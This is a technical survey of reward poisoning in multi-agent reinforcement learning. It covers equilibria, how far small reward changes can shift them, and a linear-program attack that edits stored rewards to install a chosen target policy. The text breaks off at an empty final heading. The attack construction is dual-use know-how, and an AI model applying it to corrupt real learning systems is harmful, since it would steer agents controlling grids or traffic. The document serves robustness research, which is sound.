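# Robustness of Learned Equilibria to Adversarial Reward Perturbation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

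## Markov games, equilibria and the reward signal

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to control traffic signals, voltage in power grids, and swarms of robots or drones. Because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, there is usually no behaviour that is best whatever the others do. Learning algorithms instead search for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

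The agents infer the equilibrium from their rewards, which can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the accidental case, in which a faulty sensor or software bug shows the agent a high reward where the true reward is small, and the agent comes to prefer the faulty state. An attacker with access to the rewards can also deliberately change what a learner sees in order to change what it learns, which is called reward poisoning. With several learners, reward poisoning can move the whole group to a joint behaviour the attacker chooses. Robustness researchers study how much tampering this takes and what a learner can still guarantee under it.

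### The game

The standard model is the Markov game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. It has n agents, a set of states, and episodes of H steps. At each step, all the agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Their combined choice, called the joint action, determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single step is a payoff table. Many results on poisoning start from the payoff table.

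The model does not restrict how the agents' rewards relate to each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, while in a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward. The term "general-sum" covers both cases and everything in between.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for how one agent acts in each state, and a joint policy is such a rule for every agent. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes product policies, in which the agents randomise independently, from correlated policies, in which they can coordinate using a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light.

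Two functions measure how well an agent does under a joint policy π. Its value V is the total reward it can expect from the current state to the end of the episode if everybody follows π. Its Q function is the same expectation when the agents first take some joint action a and return to π afterwards. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define both backwards from the last step. At step H nothing follows, so Q is just the reward. At an earlier step h,

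Q_h(s, a) = R_h(s, a) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′),

where R is the agent's average reward, P is the probability of the next state, and the sum runs over all next states s′. If π picks actions without randomness, V_h(s) is simply Q_h(s, π_h(s)). The recursion has a consequence for tampering. A reward at a late step enters the Q values of every earlier step that can lead to it, so an attacker can change a decision at step 1 by editing rewards at step H.

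### Four kinds of equilibrium

Hold everyone's policy fixed except one agent's. The policy that then earns this agent the most is its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent already plays a best response, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. Learners working from limited data only ever get near one, and the Nash gap measures how near:

Gap(π) = the largest value, over agents i, of [V_i(best response to the others) − V_i(π)].

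The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and at most α at an α-approximate one. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), for example, uses it as a metric. In work on poisoning, the values in the formula must come from the true rewards, because after a successful attack the agents may be at an exact Nash equilibrium of the rewards they saw, with no evidence that anything is wrong, and still have a large gap in the game they are actually playing.

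Outside special cases such as two-player zero-sum games, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general algorithm exists. Much of the field therefore uses two weaker equilibrium concepts that allow correlated policies.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ in what an agent knows when it decides whether to deviate. In the traffic light example, a coarse correlated equilibrium requires that a driver who must choose before seeing the light cannot gain by ignoring it. A correlated equilibrium requires that the driver cannot gain by disobeying even after seeing the light, for example by going on red. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because an agent that sees its signal first has more ways to deviate. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

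Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that can learn both weaker kinds of equilibrium. With S states and at most A actions per agent, it finds an α-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in roughly H⁵SA/α² episodes and an α-approximate correlated equilibrium in roughly H⁵SA²/α². The first figure also applies to Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Neither expression includes the number of agents.

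The remaining kind, a dominant-strategy equilibrium, is much stronger than a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's action is best whatever the others do, so no agent needs to predict the others' behaviour. The equilibrium is strict with margin ι if the prescribed action beats every alternative by at least ι, in every state and against every combination of the others' actions. Most games have no dominant-strategy equilibrium. Where a strict one exists, it is unique, and Wu and colleagues conclude that learners will play it by assuming only the small margin and that learners never take dominated actions. An attacker has reason to create such an equilibrium because it is unique and relies on so weak an assumption about the learners.

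### Regret, and how it leads to equilibrium

In many learning algorithms, each agent tries to keep its own regret low rather than computing an equilibrium directly. External regret is the reward an agent lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and R(T) denotes a bound on it after T steps. Typical algorithms achieve R(T) of order √T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares the agent's reward with the most it could have earned by choosing a substitute for each action and using it wherever that action was played. For example, the agent could replace every left with right and keep its other choices unchanged.

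Two classical results connect these quantities to equilibria. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) states both for repeated normal-form games.

The first result concerns two-player zero-sum games. If the players' external regrets over T rounds are R₁ and R₂, their average strategies form an (R₁ + R₂)/T-approximate Nash equilibrium. Player 1's regret is what the best fixed strategy would have earned over T rounds against player 2's average strategy, minus what player 1 actually earned. Player 2's regret is what player 2 actually lost, minus the least it could have lost over those rounds with a fixed strategy against player 1's average strategy. Player 1's earnings equal player 2's losses, so adding the regrets cancels these terms and leaves T times the players' combined per-round gain from deviating from their average strategies. With 10,000 rounds and a regret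 of 100 each, neither player can gain more than 0.02 per round by deviating. This guarantee applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies in the final round may be far from equilibrium.

The second result covers general-sum games with any number of players. If every agent's swap regret over T rounds is at most R, then the time-averaged joint play is an R/T-approximate correlated equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since swap regret is measured against the same deviations that a correlated equilibrium must rule out.

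*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) explains that in general-sum games, low external regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, and a strategic opponent can manipulate algorithms that guarantee nothing stronger. Minimising swap regret prevents this manipulation but is much harder. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, where a coarse correlated equilibrium implies a Nash equilibrium. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, shows that if the players in an α-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game instead randomise independently, each with the same action frequencies as before, the result is a 2α-approximate Nash equilibrium. Removing the correlation changes either player's payoff by at most α, and the other α bounds what a player could gain by deviating from the original equilibrium.

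Both links hold for whatever rewards the agents receive. Agents with low regret on altered rewards will therefore reach an equilibrium of the altered game, by the same proof and at the same rate. A better learning algorithm does not protect against the alteration, and a faster one may reach the wrong equilibrium sooner.

Regret is harder to keep low in Markov games with many steps than in games described by a payoff table. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, cite a lower bound for an agent facing an arbitrary opponent in an unknown game: over T episodes of H steps, its regret must grow at least like the smaller of √(2^H · T) and T. With 40 steps per episode, regret therefore grows in proportion to T for about the first trillion episodes. Their own positive result requires all the agents to run the same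 algorithm. Swap regret is then of order T^(3/4) if each agent sees its exact Q function, and T^(8/9) if it sees only the losses along the path it took and play reaches every state often enough.

### Why several agents differ from one

A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so an attacker facing a single learner has a clear goal, which is to make some other policy look optimal. With two agents, there may not be an optimal policy of any kind. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some reply, so a player has to randomise, and how well any strategy does depends on the opponent.

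Equilibrium only partly replaces optimality as a standard for learned policies, because a game may have many equilibria. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road have two good equilibria, one where both keep left and one where both keep right. Which equilibrium the learners reach can depend on the algorithm and on chance, and the difference may matter a great deal. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, so converging to one does not guarantee a good outcome. Having several equilibria can help an attacker, since a small change to the rewards may be enough to move agents from one existing equilibrium to another. But if the attacker has only made the target policy one equilibrium among several, the agents may not choose it.

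For each agent, the others are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they update their policies. Erez and colleagues show that an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process within any single episode, and that the cumulative change in the other agents' policies governs how much this process drifts between episodes. Their algorithm works because it limits how much every agent's policy changes. Because the agents are coupled in this way, an attacker who alters one agent's rewards also affects the others through that agent's changed behaviour, even if their own rewards stay correct.

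Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state, and each agent's reward may differ for all of them. No dataset will contain them all. Coverage describes how well the data represent the joint policies that matter. Uniform coverage means the data represent every joint policy, while unilateral coverage requires only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it. In this example, unilateral coverage of a deterministic equilibrium in one state requires 91 joint actions.

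### The path a reward takes

The reward channel is how rewards reach the learner, either through a fixed dataset in offline learning or through live experience in online learning.

An offline dataset records K episodes of past play, each with H entries. Each entry contains the state, the joint action and one reward per agent. The learners typically average the recorded rewards for each state and joint action, allow for uncertainty where records are few, and solve the resulting game. They cannot try an action again, so anyone who can edit the dataset between collection and learning can change the game the learners solve. Wu and colleagues consider agents that see everyone's actions but only their own rewards, which is natural where rewards are private. These agents cannot detect an edit by comparing their rewards with other agents' rewards.

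Some datasets contain no rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two recorded runs they prefer, and the learner infers a reward function that fits their answers. These preference labels take the place of recorded rewards, so flipping a label is a way to alter the reward signal. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) discusses this attack alongside older attacks on rewards, actions and state transitions.

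In online learning, the agents act, the environment produces a reward for each of them, the agents update, and the cycle repeats. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker positioned between the environment and the agents. The attacker observes states, actions and rewards, and may replace any reward before the agent receives it. The agents do not know that the attacker exists, so they attribute the false reward to the action they just took. How much of the tampering they could notice depends on their feedback. Under bandit feedback, an agent sees only the reward for the action it played, while under full-information feedback it sees the reward each of its actions would have produced.

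Researchers measure tampering differently in offline and online learning. Offline, they usually use the contamination fraction ε, the share of data points that an attacker may replace with anything. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) use ε in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* to study how close to a Nash equilibrium a learner can still get. Online, researchers usually use the corruption level C, the total change to rewards or utilities over the run, which doesn't limit how many of them an attacker may change.

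Tsuchiya and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reward corruption in the online setting. In the first, the agent observes a false reward but still earns the true one, which it does not see, so regret on true rewards is the natural measure. In the second, the corruption changes the payoff itself and the agent earns the reward it observes, so the natural measure is regret on observed rewards.

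### Describing an attacker

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same four features apply to reward poisoning, where the attacker's capabilities are what it may change.

The attacker's goal takes two main forms. The attacker may want the agents to learn a particular joint policy, called the target policy, which need not be an equilibrium of the true game. Or it may have its own reward function and want the agents to behave in whatever way maximises it. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the first as a special case of the second, in which the attacker earns 1 whenever the victim's action matches the target and 0 otherwise. Sabotage is another special case, in which the attacker earns the negative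 of the victim's reward. The paper also restricts the attacker to a set of feasible changes, since crude ones would reveal the attack. Such a limit can also help a defender, because a robust planner that knows the range in which the true rewards must lie can treat that range as an uncertainty set and plan for the worst reward function in it.

Wu and colleagues study an attacker on stored data and Liu and Lai one on live learning, and the two differ on every feature.

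| Feature | Attacker on stored data | Attacker on live learning |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The whole original dataset, but not the learners' algorithm | The full game; or only its target policy; or only its own reward function |
| Acts | Once, before the agents see the data | At any step, while the agents learn |
| May change | Any stored reward of any agent, at a cost equal to the total change | Rewards, actions or both, at a cost that adds up over the run |
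| Wants | A target policy | A target policy or the most reward by its own measure |

Reward poisoning works through learning, so a false reward has no effect on what the agents do once training has stopped and their policies are fixed. Other attacks can affect agents after training. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) considers attacks that distort what trained agents observe, and *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks that take over some of the agents at deployment.

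## How far a small change in rewards can move an equilibrium

Suppose an attacker or a faulty sensor changes each agent's average reward for every state and joint action by at most δ, while the transition probabilities stay the same. The agents find an exact equilibrium of the altered game and then play it in the true one. If δ is small enough, no agent can gain much by deviating, but what the agents do and what they earn may still change a lot.

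### The gain from deviating

Start with a game of one step. Let V be an agent's expected true reward, V′ its expected altered reward, and π an equilibrium of the altered game. If the agent deviates while the others keep to π, then

V(deviation) ≤ V′(deviation) + δ ≤ V′(π) + δ ≤ V(π) + 2δ.

The outer inequalities hold because changing each reward by at most δ changes their average by at most δ. The middle one holds because no agent gains by deviating from π under the altered rewards. So no agent can gain more than 2δ by deviating from π in the true game.

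*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) proves a stronger version for two players. In an equilibrium of the altered game, every action an agent ever plays earns within 2δ of its best action under the true rewards, whereas an ordinary approximate equilibrium may include a much worse action if the agent rarely plays it. The paper also proves the converse, that any pair of strategies with this property is an exact equilibrium of some game whose rewards all lie within δ of the true ones. Let M be the most an agent can earn against the other's strategy. The construction shifts the rewards of each action the agent plays until that action earns exactly M − δ, and lowers any unused action that earns more than this to the same level. The played actions earned between M − 2δ and M, and the unused ones at most M, so no shift exceeds δ. The two results together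 determine exactly which pairs of strategies an attacker can turn into an equilibrium by changing each reward by at most δ.

Changing the rewards does not change how likely a fixed joint policy is to produce any given sequence of states and actions, so the policy's value over H steps changes by at most Hδ. Replacing δ with Hδ in the chain above then limits the gain from deviating to 2Hδ. No smaller bound holds in general. If one action earns 2δ more than another at every step, an attacker can make them tie by lowering the first action's reward by δ and raising the second's by δ. Always playing the second action is then an equilibrium of the altered game, but in the true game it earns the agent 2Hδ less than always playing the first.

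The same proof covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, since it does not require the agents to randomise independently. It also works for other errors in the values. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses it for agents whose policies depend only on recent history. In that setting, an error of e in each value adds 2e to the Nash gap.

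Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove the corresponding result for games that never end, in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. The gain is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), with 1/(1 − γ) replacing H. If the learners reach only an approximate equilibrium of the altered game, their error is added to this bound.

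*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) extends the two-way correspondence to games with several stages. Deterministic policies form an equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs exactly when no agent could gain much by deviating, with the gain measured at the time of the deviation.

### The value of a zero-sum game

Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives player 1 the same expected reward, called the value of the game. If the altered game is also zero-sum, its value differs from the true game's value by at most Hδ. Player 1's equilibrium policy from the true game guarantees at least the true value in that game, so it guarantees at least that value minus Hδ under the altered rewards. Similarly, player 2's equilibrium policy from the true game holds player 1 to at most the true value plus Hδ under the altered rewards.

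The players' actual returns are also close to the true value. Subramanian and colleagues show that a player in an α-approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game earns at least the value minus α, because otherwise it could gain more than α by switching to its equilibrium policy. Here α = 2Hδ, so neither player falls more than 2Hδ short of the value. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither exceeds it by more than 2Hδ either. This holds even if the attacker changes the two players' rewards separately, so that the altered game is no longer zero-sum.

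### When the policy itself survives

An equilibrium without randomness is strict with margin ι if any agent that deviates alone loses at least ι. This condition is weaker than requiring the same margin of a dominant-strategy equilibrium, because it applies only while the other agents keep to the equilibrium. In a one-step game, an attacker can lower the reward for the prescribed action by δ and raise the reward for an alternative by δ, which shrinks the margin by 2δ. The equilibrium therefore survives if ι exceeds 2δ, and an attacker who can change each reward by more than ι/2 can break it. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) describes the survival of strict equilibria under small payoff changes as a familiar property, and the margin measures how large those changes can be.

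With several steps, a deviation can change which states come next, so the comparison must use the Q values of π. At step h, a Q value adds up H − h + 1 expected rewards, so it moves by at most (H − h + 1)δ, and the difference between two of them moves by at most twice that. The policy π remains an equilibrium if its margin in Q values, in every state at step h, exceeds

2(H − h + 1)δ.

Checking one step at a time is enough, because a longer deviation can increase an agent's return only if some single step of it does. A margin above 2Hδ at every decision is enough to preserve the equilibrium. With H = 40 steps and δ = 0.01, the last decision needs a margin above 0.02 and the first needs one above 0.80. Early decisions need larger margins because the attacker can slightly lower every later reward on one path and slightly raise every later reward on another.

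A smaller margin is enough when actions have little influence on future states. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the next-state probabilities after the prescribed action and after a deviation. This distance is 0 if the two actions lead to the same states equally often and 1 if they never lead to the same state. A margin above 2δ + 2d(H − h)δ is enough. If actions do not affect the next state, the one-step margin of 2δ is enough at every step, however long the game.

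Agents may not play an equilibrium that survives a change in rewards, because the game may have others. For zero-sum games, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* that a deterministic equilibrium is unique exactly when it is strict in every state and step. A large enough margin therefore keeps the policy in place as the only equilibrium, as long as the altered game is still zero-sum.

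An arbitrarily small change in rewards can remove an equilibrium that requires randomising, since an agent randomises only between actions that earn the same expected reward. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. If a win on two heads pays 1.01 instead, the equilibrium probability of heads falls to about 49.9%, so the old equilibrium no longer holds but there is a new one close to it. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robust equilibria, which remain equilibria in every slightly altered game, from essential ones, for which every slightly altered game has an equilibrium nearby.

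Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Doraszelski and Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games approximate them. The proof does not quantify how near those games must be, although that is the most important figure for a particular system.

Margins also require a finite set of actions. A robot choosing a steering angle always has alternatives arbitrarily close to its best choice that earn almost the same reward. Lotidis and colleagues prove that in games with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small change to one player's payoffs can destroy any equilibrium, although the gain from deviating stays within 2δ. They therefore measure a change by how much it alters the slope of the payoffs, and find that only certain equilibria at the edge of the action range are robust. A large family of no-regret learning rules converges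 to these equilibria with high probability if play starts nearby, even with noisy feedback. But their theorem is for noise that averages to zero, and an attacker's changes may not.

### A game in which a tiny change is very costly

Two players each choose A or B. The table gives player 1's reward, then player 2's, before and after an attack that changes each reward by at most 0.01.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | True rewards | Altered rewards |
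|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10, 10 | 9.99, 9.99 |
| A, B | 0, 9.99 | 0, 10 |
| B, A | 9.99, 0 | 10, 0 |
| B, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under the true rewards, (A,A) and (B,B) are both strict equilibria. A player who deviates from (A,A) loses 0.01, and one who deviates from (B,B) loses 1. The attack lowers each player's reward at (A,A) by 0.01 and raises the reward for deviating from it by 0.01. B is now strictly dominant, because it is better by 0.01 if the other player chooses A and by 1 if the other chooses B. Agents that had settled on (A,A) and retrain on the altered rewards therefore move to (B,B), and each agent's true payoff falls from 10 to 1.

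The Nash gap is zero both before and after the attack, because (B,B) was always an equilibrium of the true game. An auditor who measured the gap would find nothing wrong, even with exact knowledge of the true rewards. The 2δ bound on the gap holds here, but it does not limit the loss.

The attack needs only small changes in rewards because the margin of (A,A) is 0.01, so any change above 0.005 can break that equilibrium. Making (A,B) an equilibrium would take much larger changes. Player 1 earns 0 there and would earn 1 by switching to B, so by Balcan and Braverman's result the attacker needs changes of at least 0.5. The total change an attack requires also depends on how many rewards the attacker must alter.

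Agents that start by choosing at random would probably reach (B,B) without any attack, because a player prefers A only if the other chooses A with probability above 100/101, or about 99.0%. The example therefore matters mainly for agents that already coordinate on (A,A), perhaps because their designers started them there. It also shows that an equilibrium's survival is only a weak form of protection. If the attacker changes the same rewards by only 0.004, (A,A) survives with a margin of 0.002, but the required probability rises to 99.8%.

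Research on global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with slight private noise, supports the same caution. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (Golden, 2026) explains that such noise often leaves a single equilibrium where the noiseless game had many. In games with two players and two actions, the noise favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do, here (B,B).

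Under the altered rewards, a player at (A,A) can gain only 0.01 by switching, so learners that accept a 0.01-approximate equilibrium might stay there. More generally, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) prove in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games* that every equilibrium of the original game is the limit of approximate equilibria of the altered games as the alteration shrinks. To be sure of moving the learners, an attacker must therefore make the gain from switching larger than their tolerance.

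Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether, in general-sum games, the learned policy must earn about as much as some equilibrium of the true game. The example also bears on this question if the right-hand column holds the true rewards and the left-hand column the mistaken ones. The only true equilibrium is then (B,B), which gives each learner 1, but the learners may settle on (A,A) and earn 9.99 each. The difference stays near 9 however small the 0.01 becomes, so no general bound on it can depend on δ alone.

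With many agents, small errors can also build up during play. *The Price of Uncertainty*, by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, studies agents that repeatedly switch to whatever looks best while their costs fluctuate slightly. In some games, extremely small fluctuations lead the group to states with a much higher total cost, while other games stay stable. *The price of uncertainty for social consensus* (2025) quantifies this for n agents in a network who each want to match their neighbours. If they misjudge their costs by a factor of up to 1 + ε, the total cost can grow by a factor of order ε²n², so ten times as many agents can make the increase a hundred times larger at the same ε. When ε is above roughly n^(−1/4), the increase cannot exceed this order.

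### Robust gap, robust policy, robust payoff

In a zero-sum game, the policy can jump just as suddenly while the players' earnings barely change. Suppose player 1 earns 0 when both players choose the same action, 0.005 at (A,B) and −0.005 at (B,A), and player 2 earns the opposite. A is strictly dominant for both. Swapping the two nonzero rewards changes each by 0.01 and makes B strictly dominant for both. Both players switch from A to B, but each still earns 0, so the value of the game is unchanged.

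Robustness of the gap, of the policy and of the payoff are therefore three different properties. The 2Hδ bound limits the Nash gap in every game, as does any learning guarantee that covers only that gap. For a single learner, a bound on the gap also limits the loss in payoff, because the gap is the shortfall from the best possible policy. The same is true in two-player zero-sum games, where a small gap keeps payoffs close to the game's value. In general-sum games, agents can lose nine tenths of their reward even when the system meets a strict limit on its Nash gap.

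With a large enough margin, the policy remains an equilibrium under the altered rewards, and the agents' true payoffs do not change if they keep playing it. They may switch to another equilibrium unless this one is unique. In zero-sum games, a strict equilibrium is always unique. In general-sum games, a dominant-strategy equilibrium with the same margin remains unique because the prescribed actions are still dominant under the altered rewards.

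Some definitions of stability do not account for which equilibrium the agents play. Balcan and Braverman call a game stable if every equilibrium of a slightly altered game is close to some equilibrium of the original. The two-action game is very stable by this definition. It has three equilibria, and in the third both players choose A about 99.0% of the time. After reward changes of up to 0.01, every equilibrium has probabilities within 0.02 of one of these three. The attack succeeds because the equilibrium it produces is close to an original equilibrium that the agents were not playing. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues likewise warn in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games* that when equilibria are far apart, predicting how players will behave may be impossible even in principle.

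*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) makes payoff stability a separate requirement when players' time preferences are uncertain. A weakly robust equilibrium is a single policy that stays approximately optimal for each player across all nearby preferences, and a robust one must also keep its payoffs nearly constant. When rewards change by at most δ, any fixed policy meets the second requirement automatically, since its value changes by at most Hδ. Large losses arise only when the agents switch policies. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) computes a robust Nash equilibrium by planning for the worst rewards in an uncertainty set. This equilibrium guarantees each agent a minimum payoff, but only while the others keep to their equilibrium policies.

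## Poisoning the rewards in a fixed dataset

An attacker who edits a stored dataset does not know which algorithm the agents will use on it, or which equilibrium they would pick if the edited game had several. Wu and colleagues, in their 2023 attack on general-sum games, address both problems by making the target policy a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium. The attacker looks for the edit that achieves this with the smallest total change to the stored rewards.

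### The set of plausible games

The attacker tries to control the outcome of every game that the data make plausible, because two learners with the same data may solve different games. Where there are few records, optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward and pessimistic ones subtract a penalty. If the agents simply averaged the recorded rewards, the attacker would only have to control the outcome of one game, with those averages as its rewards.

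Confidence intervals define this set. Take one state, step and joint action with N records. A reward is plausible if it lies within ρ of the recorded average and also between −b and b, the limits that everyone knows the rewards respect. Next-state probabilities are plausible if they differ in total from the recorded frequencies by no more than a similar radius. A standard choice for the reward radius is

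ρ = 2b √( log(H S Aⁿ / p) / N ),

where S is the number of states, Aⁿ is the number of joint actions when each of n agents has A actions, and p is the risk the learner accepts that some interval misses the truth. The attacker's edits move the centres of the reward intervals. They do not change the widths, which depend on the number of records, or the transitions.

### From upper and lower bounds to a linear program

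The attacker cannot check infinitely many games one by one, so Wu and colleagues bound the Q values instead, working backwards from the last step. At step H the bounds are the lowest and highest plausible rewards. At an earlier step,

Q_low(s, a) = lowest plausible reward + lowest plausible average of the next step's Q_low,

and Q_high follows the same rule with "highest" in place of "lowest". The averages run over next states and assume that everybody plays the target policy from then on. The attack then requires, for every agent, state and step, and whatever the other agents do, that

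Q_low(target action) ≥ Q_high(any other action) + ι.

If this holds, the target action is better by at least ι in every plausible game, so the target is the unique strict dominant-strategy equilibrium of each one.

This test is stricter than necessary because it allows the same future reward to be low after the target action and high after an alternative, although that reward has only one value in any single game. When actions hardly affect the next state, the attacker therefore changes the rewards more than needed, to guard against uncertainty that could not change any decision.

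The attacker minimises the total change in stored rewards subject to these inequalities. Most of this problem is linear, since an average is linear in the records and standard tricks handle absolute values. The worst-case average over next states is not linear, because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown Q values. For given Q values, though, finding the worst probabilities is a small linear program. Wu and colleagues replace it with its dual, an equivalent program in which the recorded frequencies appear as constants, which removes the products. The result is one large linear program that standard software can solve.

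The attack works even if the agents do not compute Q values. Each agent can tell from its own edited rewards alone that its target action is dominant, so the attack works whether or not the agents can see each other's rewards.

### What the dataset must contain

Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, shows that to work on every learner, the attack needs at least one record of every joint action, in every state and at every step. A learner has to assume some reward for a joint action that is missing from the dataset. It may assume that the target action earns −b there, and the attacker has no recorded reward to edit that would change this assumption.

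The records must also be numerous enough. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is feasible if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for every ρ in the dataset. The factor H + 1 comes from the most extreme edit, which sets an agent's reward to b whenever it takes its target action and to −b otherwise. Since no plausible reward exceeds b, each reward under the target policy then lies between b − ρ and b. At step 1, the target action is worth at least H(b − ρ) in total. Any other action is worth at most −b + ρ now and (H − 1)b later. The difference between the two is 2b − (H + 1)ρ.

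With b = 10, ι = 0.01 and 40 steps, ρ must stay below about 0.49. If the game has ten states and two agents with two actions each, and the learners accept a risk of p = 0.05, the formula for ρ implies that the attacker needs about 17,500 records of every joint action in every state at every step. In a one-step game with a single state, 18 records of each joint action are enough. Long games with sparse data are therefore hard to poison with certainty, but a weaker edit may still mislead the particular learners that use the data.

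### Why attacking the agents separately wastes effort

Methods for poisoning a single learner already existed, and an attacker could apply one to each agent in turn, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Wu and colleagues use a small game to show that this can change the rewards more than necessary. Each cell lists player 1's reward, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
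|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 gives each player a reward 1 higher than action 2, whatever the other player does. With enough data, an attacker who wants both players to choose action 1 does not have to change anything. A single-agent attack ignores the other player's choices, so action 1 appears to give a reward of 3 or 1, and action 2 a reward of 2 or 0. Which action looks better then depends on how often each reward occurs.

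Suppose the dataset contains the two matching joint actions ten times each and the two mismatched ones ninety times each. Action 1 then averages 1.2 for each player and action 2 averages 1.8. To reverse this order, the single-agent attack must change each player's rewards by more than 60 in total, or more than 120 across both players, for a target they would have learned anyway. However, whether the attacker can avoid these changes depends on what the agents can see. If they learn only from their own actions and rewards, the misleading averages determine what they learn.

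### The price of an attack

In a one-step game, the price depends on how far each target action is from being dominant. Fix an agent and the other agents' actions, and suppose every interval has the same radius ρ. The dominance gap is

d = best alternative's average − target action's average + 2ρ + ι,

or zero if this is negative. If the agent has two actions, the attacker must shift the two averages relative to each other by d. Shifting an average over N records by some amount costs N times that amount, so the price is N times the sum of the gaps.

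This example uses the two-action game from the previous section, in which (A,A) gives each player a reward of 10 and (B,B) gives each player 1. The dataset holds 100 records of each joint action, and all stored rewards equal the true rewards, with b = 10 and ι = 0.01. The table gives the smallest total change in stored rewards.

| Target | Learners trust the averages | Learners allow for ρ = 0.5 |
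|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 4 | 206 |
| (A,B) | 103 | 404 |

For the target (B,B), a player facing A earns 9.99 from B and 10 from A, so the gap is 0.02. A player facing B already earns 1 more from B than from A. With two players and 100 records, the total change in rewards is 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4. Since (B,B) was already an equilibrium, the attacker uses all of this change to remove (A,A) as an equilibrium.

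With ρ = 0.5, the target action must lead by 1.01 on average. The gaps grow to 1.02 against A and 0.01 against B, which add up to 1.03 per player and 206 in total.

The target (A,B) is not an equilibrium. If the learners use the average rewards directly, player 1 trails by 1 when choosing A against B, which leaves a gap of 1.01 with the required margin of 0.01. Player 2 has a gap of 0.02 when choosing B against A. The other two comparisons already have the required margin, so the attacker must change the rewards by a total of 103. With ρ = 0.5, all four comparisons have gaps, which total 4.04.

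An attacker can make the same total change by editing many records or only a few. To install (B,B) against learners that estimate rewards by averaging, it can lower both players' rewards by 0.02 in all 100 records of (A,A), or by 2 in a single (A,A) record, out of 400 records in total. Robust estimation can discount such an outlier, but it is less effective when the attacker spreads the change across many records.

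A radius of 0.5 is small for 100 records. The standard formula with p = 0.05 gives about 4.2, which raises the size of the edit needed for (B,B) to about 3,155. The edit of size 4 still works on a pessimistic learner with 100 records of every action pair, because the learner subtracts the same penalty from every average, which leaves the comparisons unchanged. The attacker needs the larger edit only to be certain of success without knowing the algorithm.

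Wu shows that when an agent has several alternatives to the target action, raising the target's reward has the lowest cost, because one increase closes the gap to all of them. The attacker lowers the alternatives' rewards only where the limit b prevents it from raising the target's reward enough. The published cost formula adds these reductions to the whole gap, so it counts part of the change twice when the limit binds. For the first entry in the table, the formula would give a cost of 6, although an edit with a cost of 4 meets every constraint.

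### Many steps and many agents

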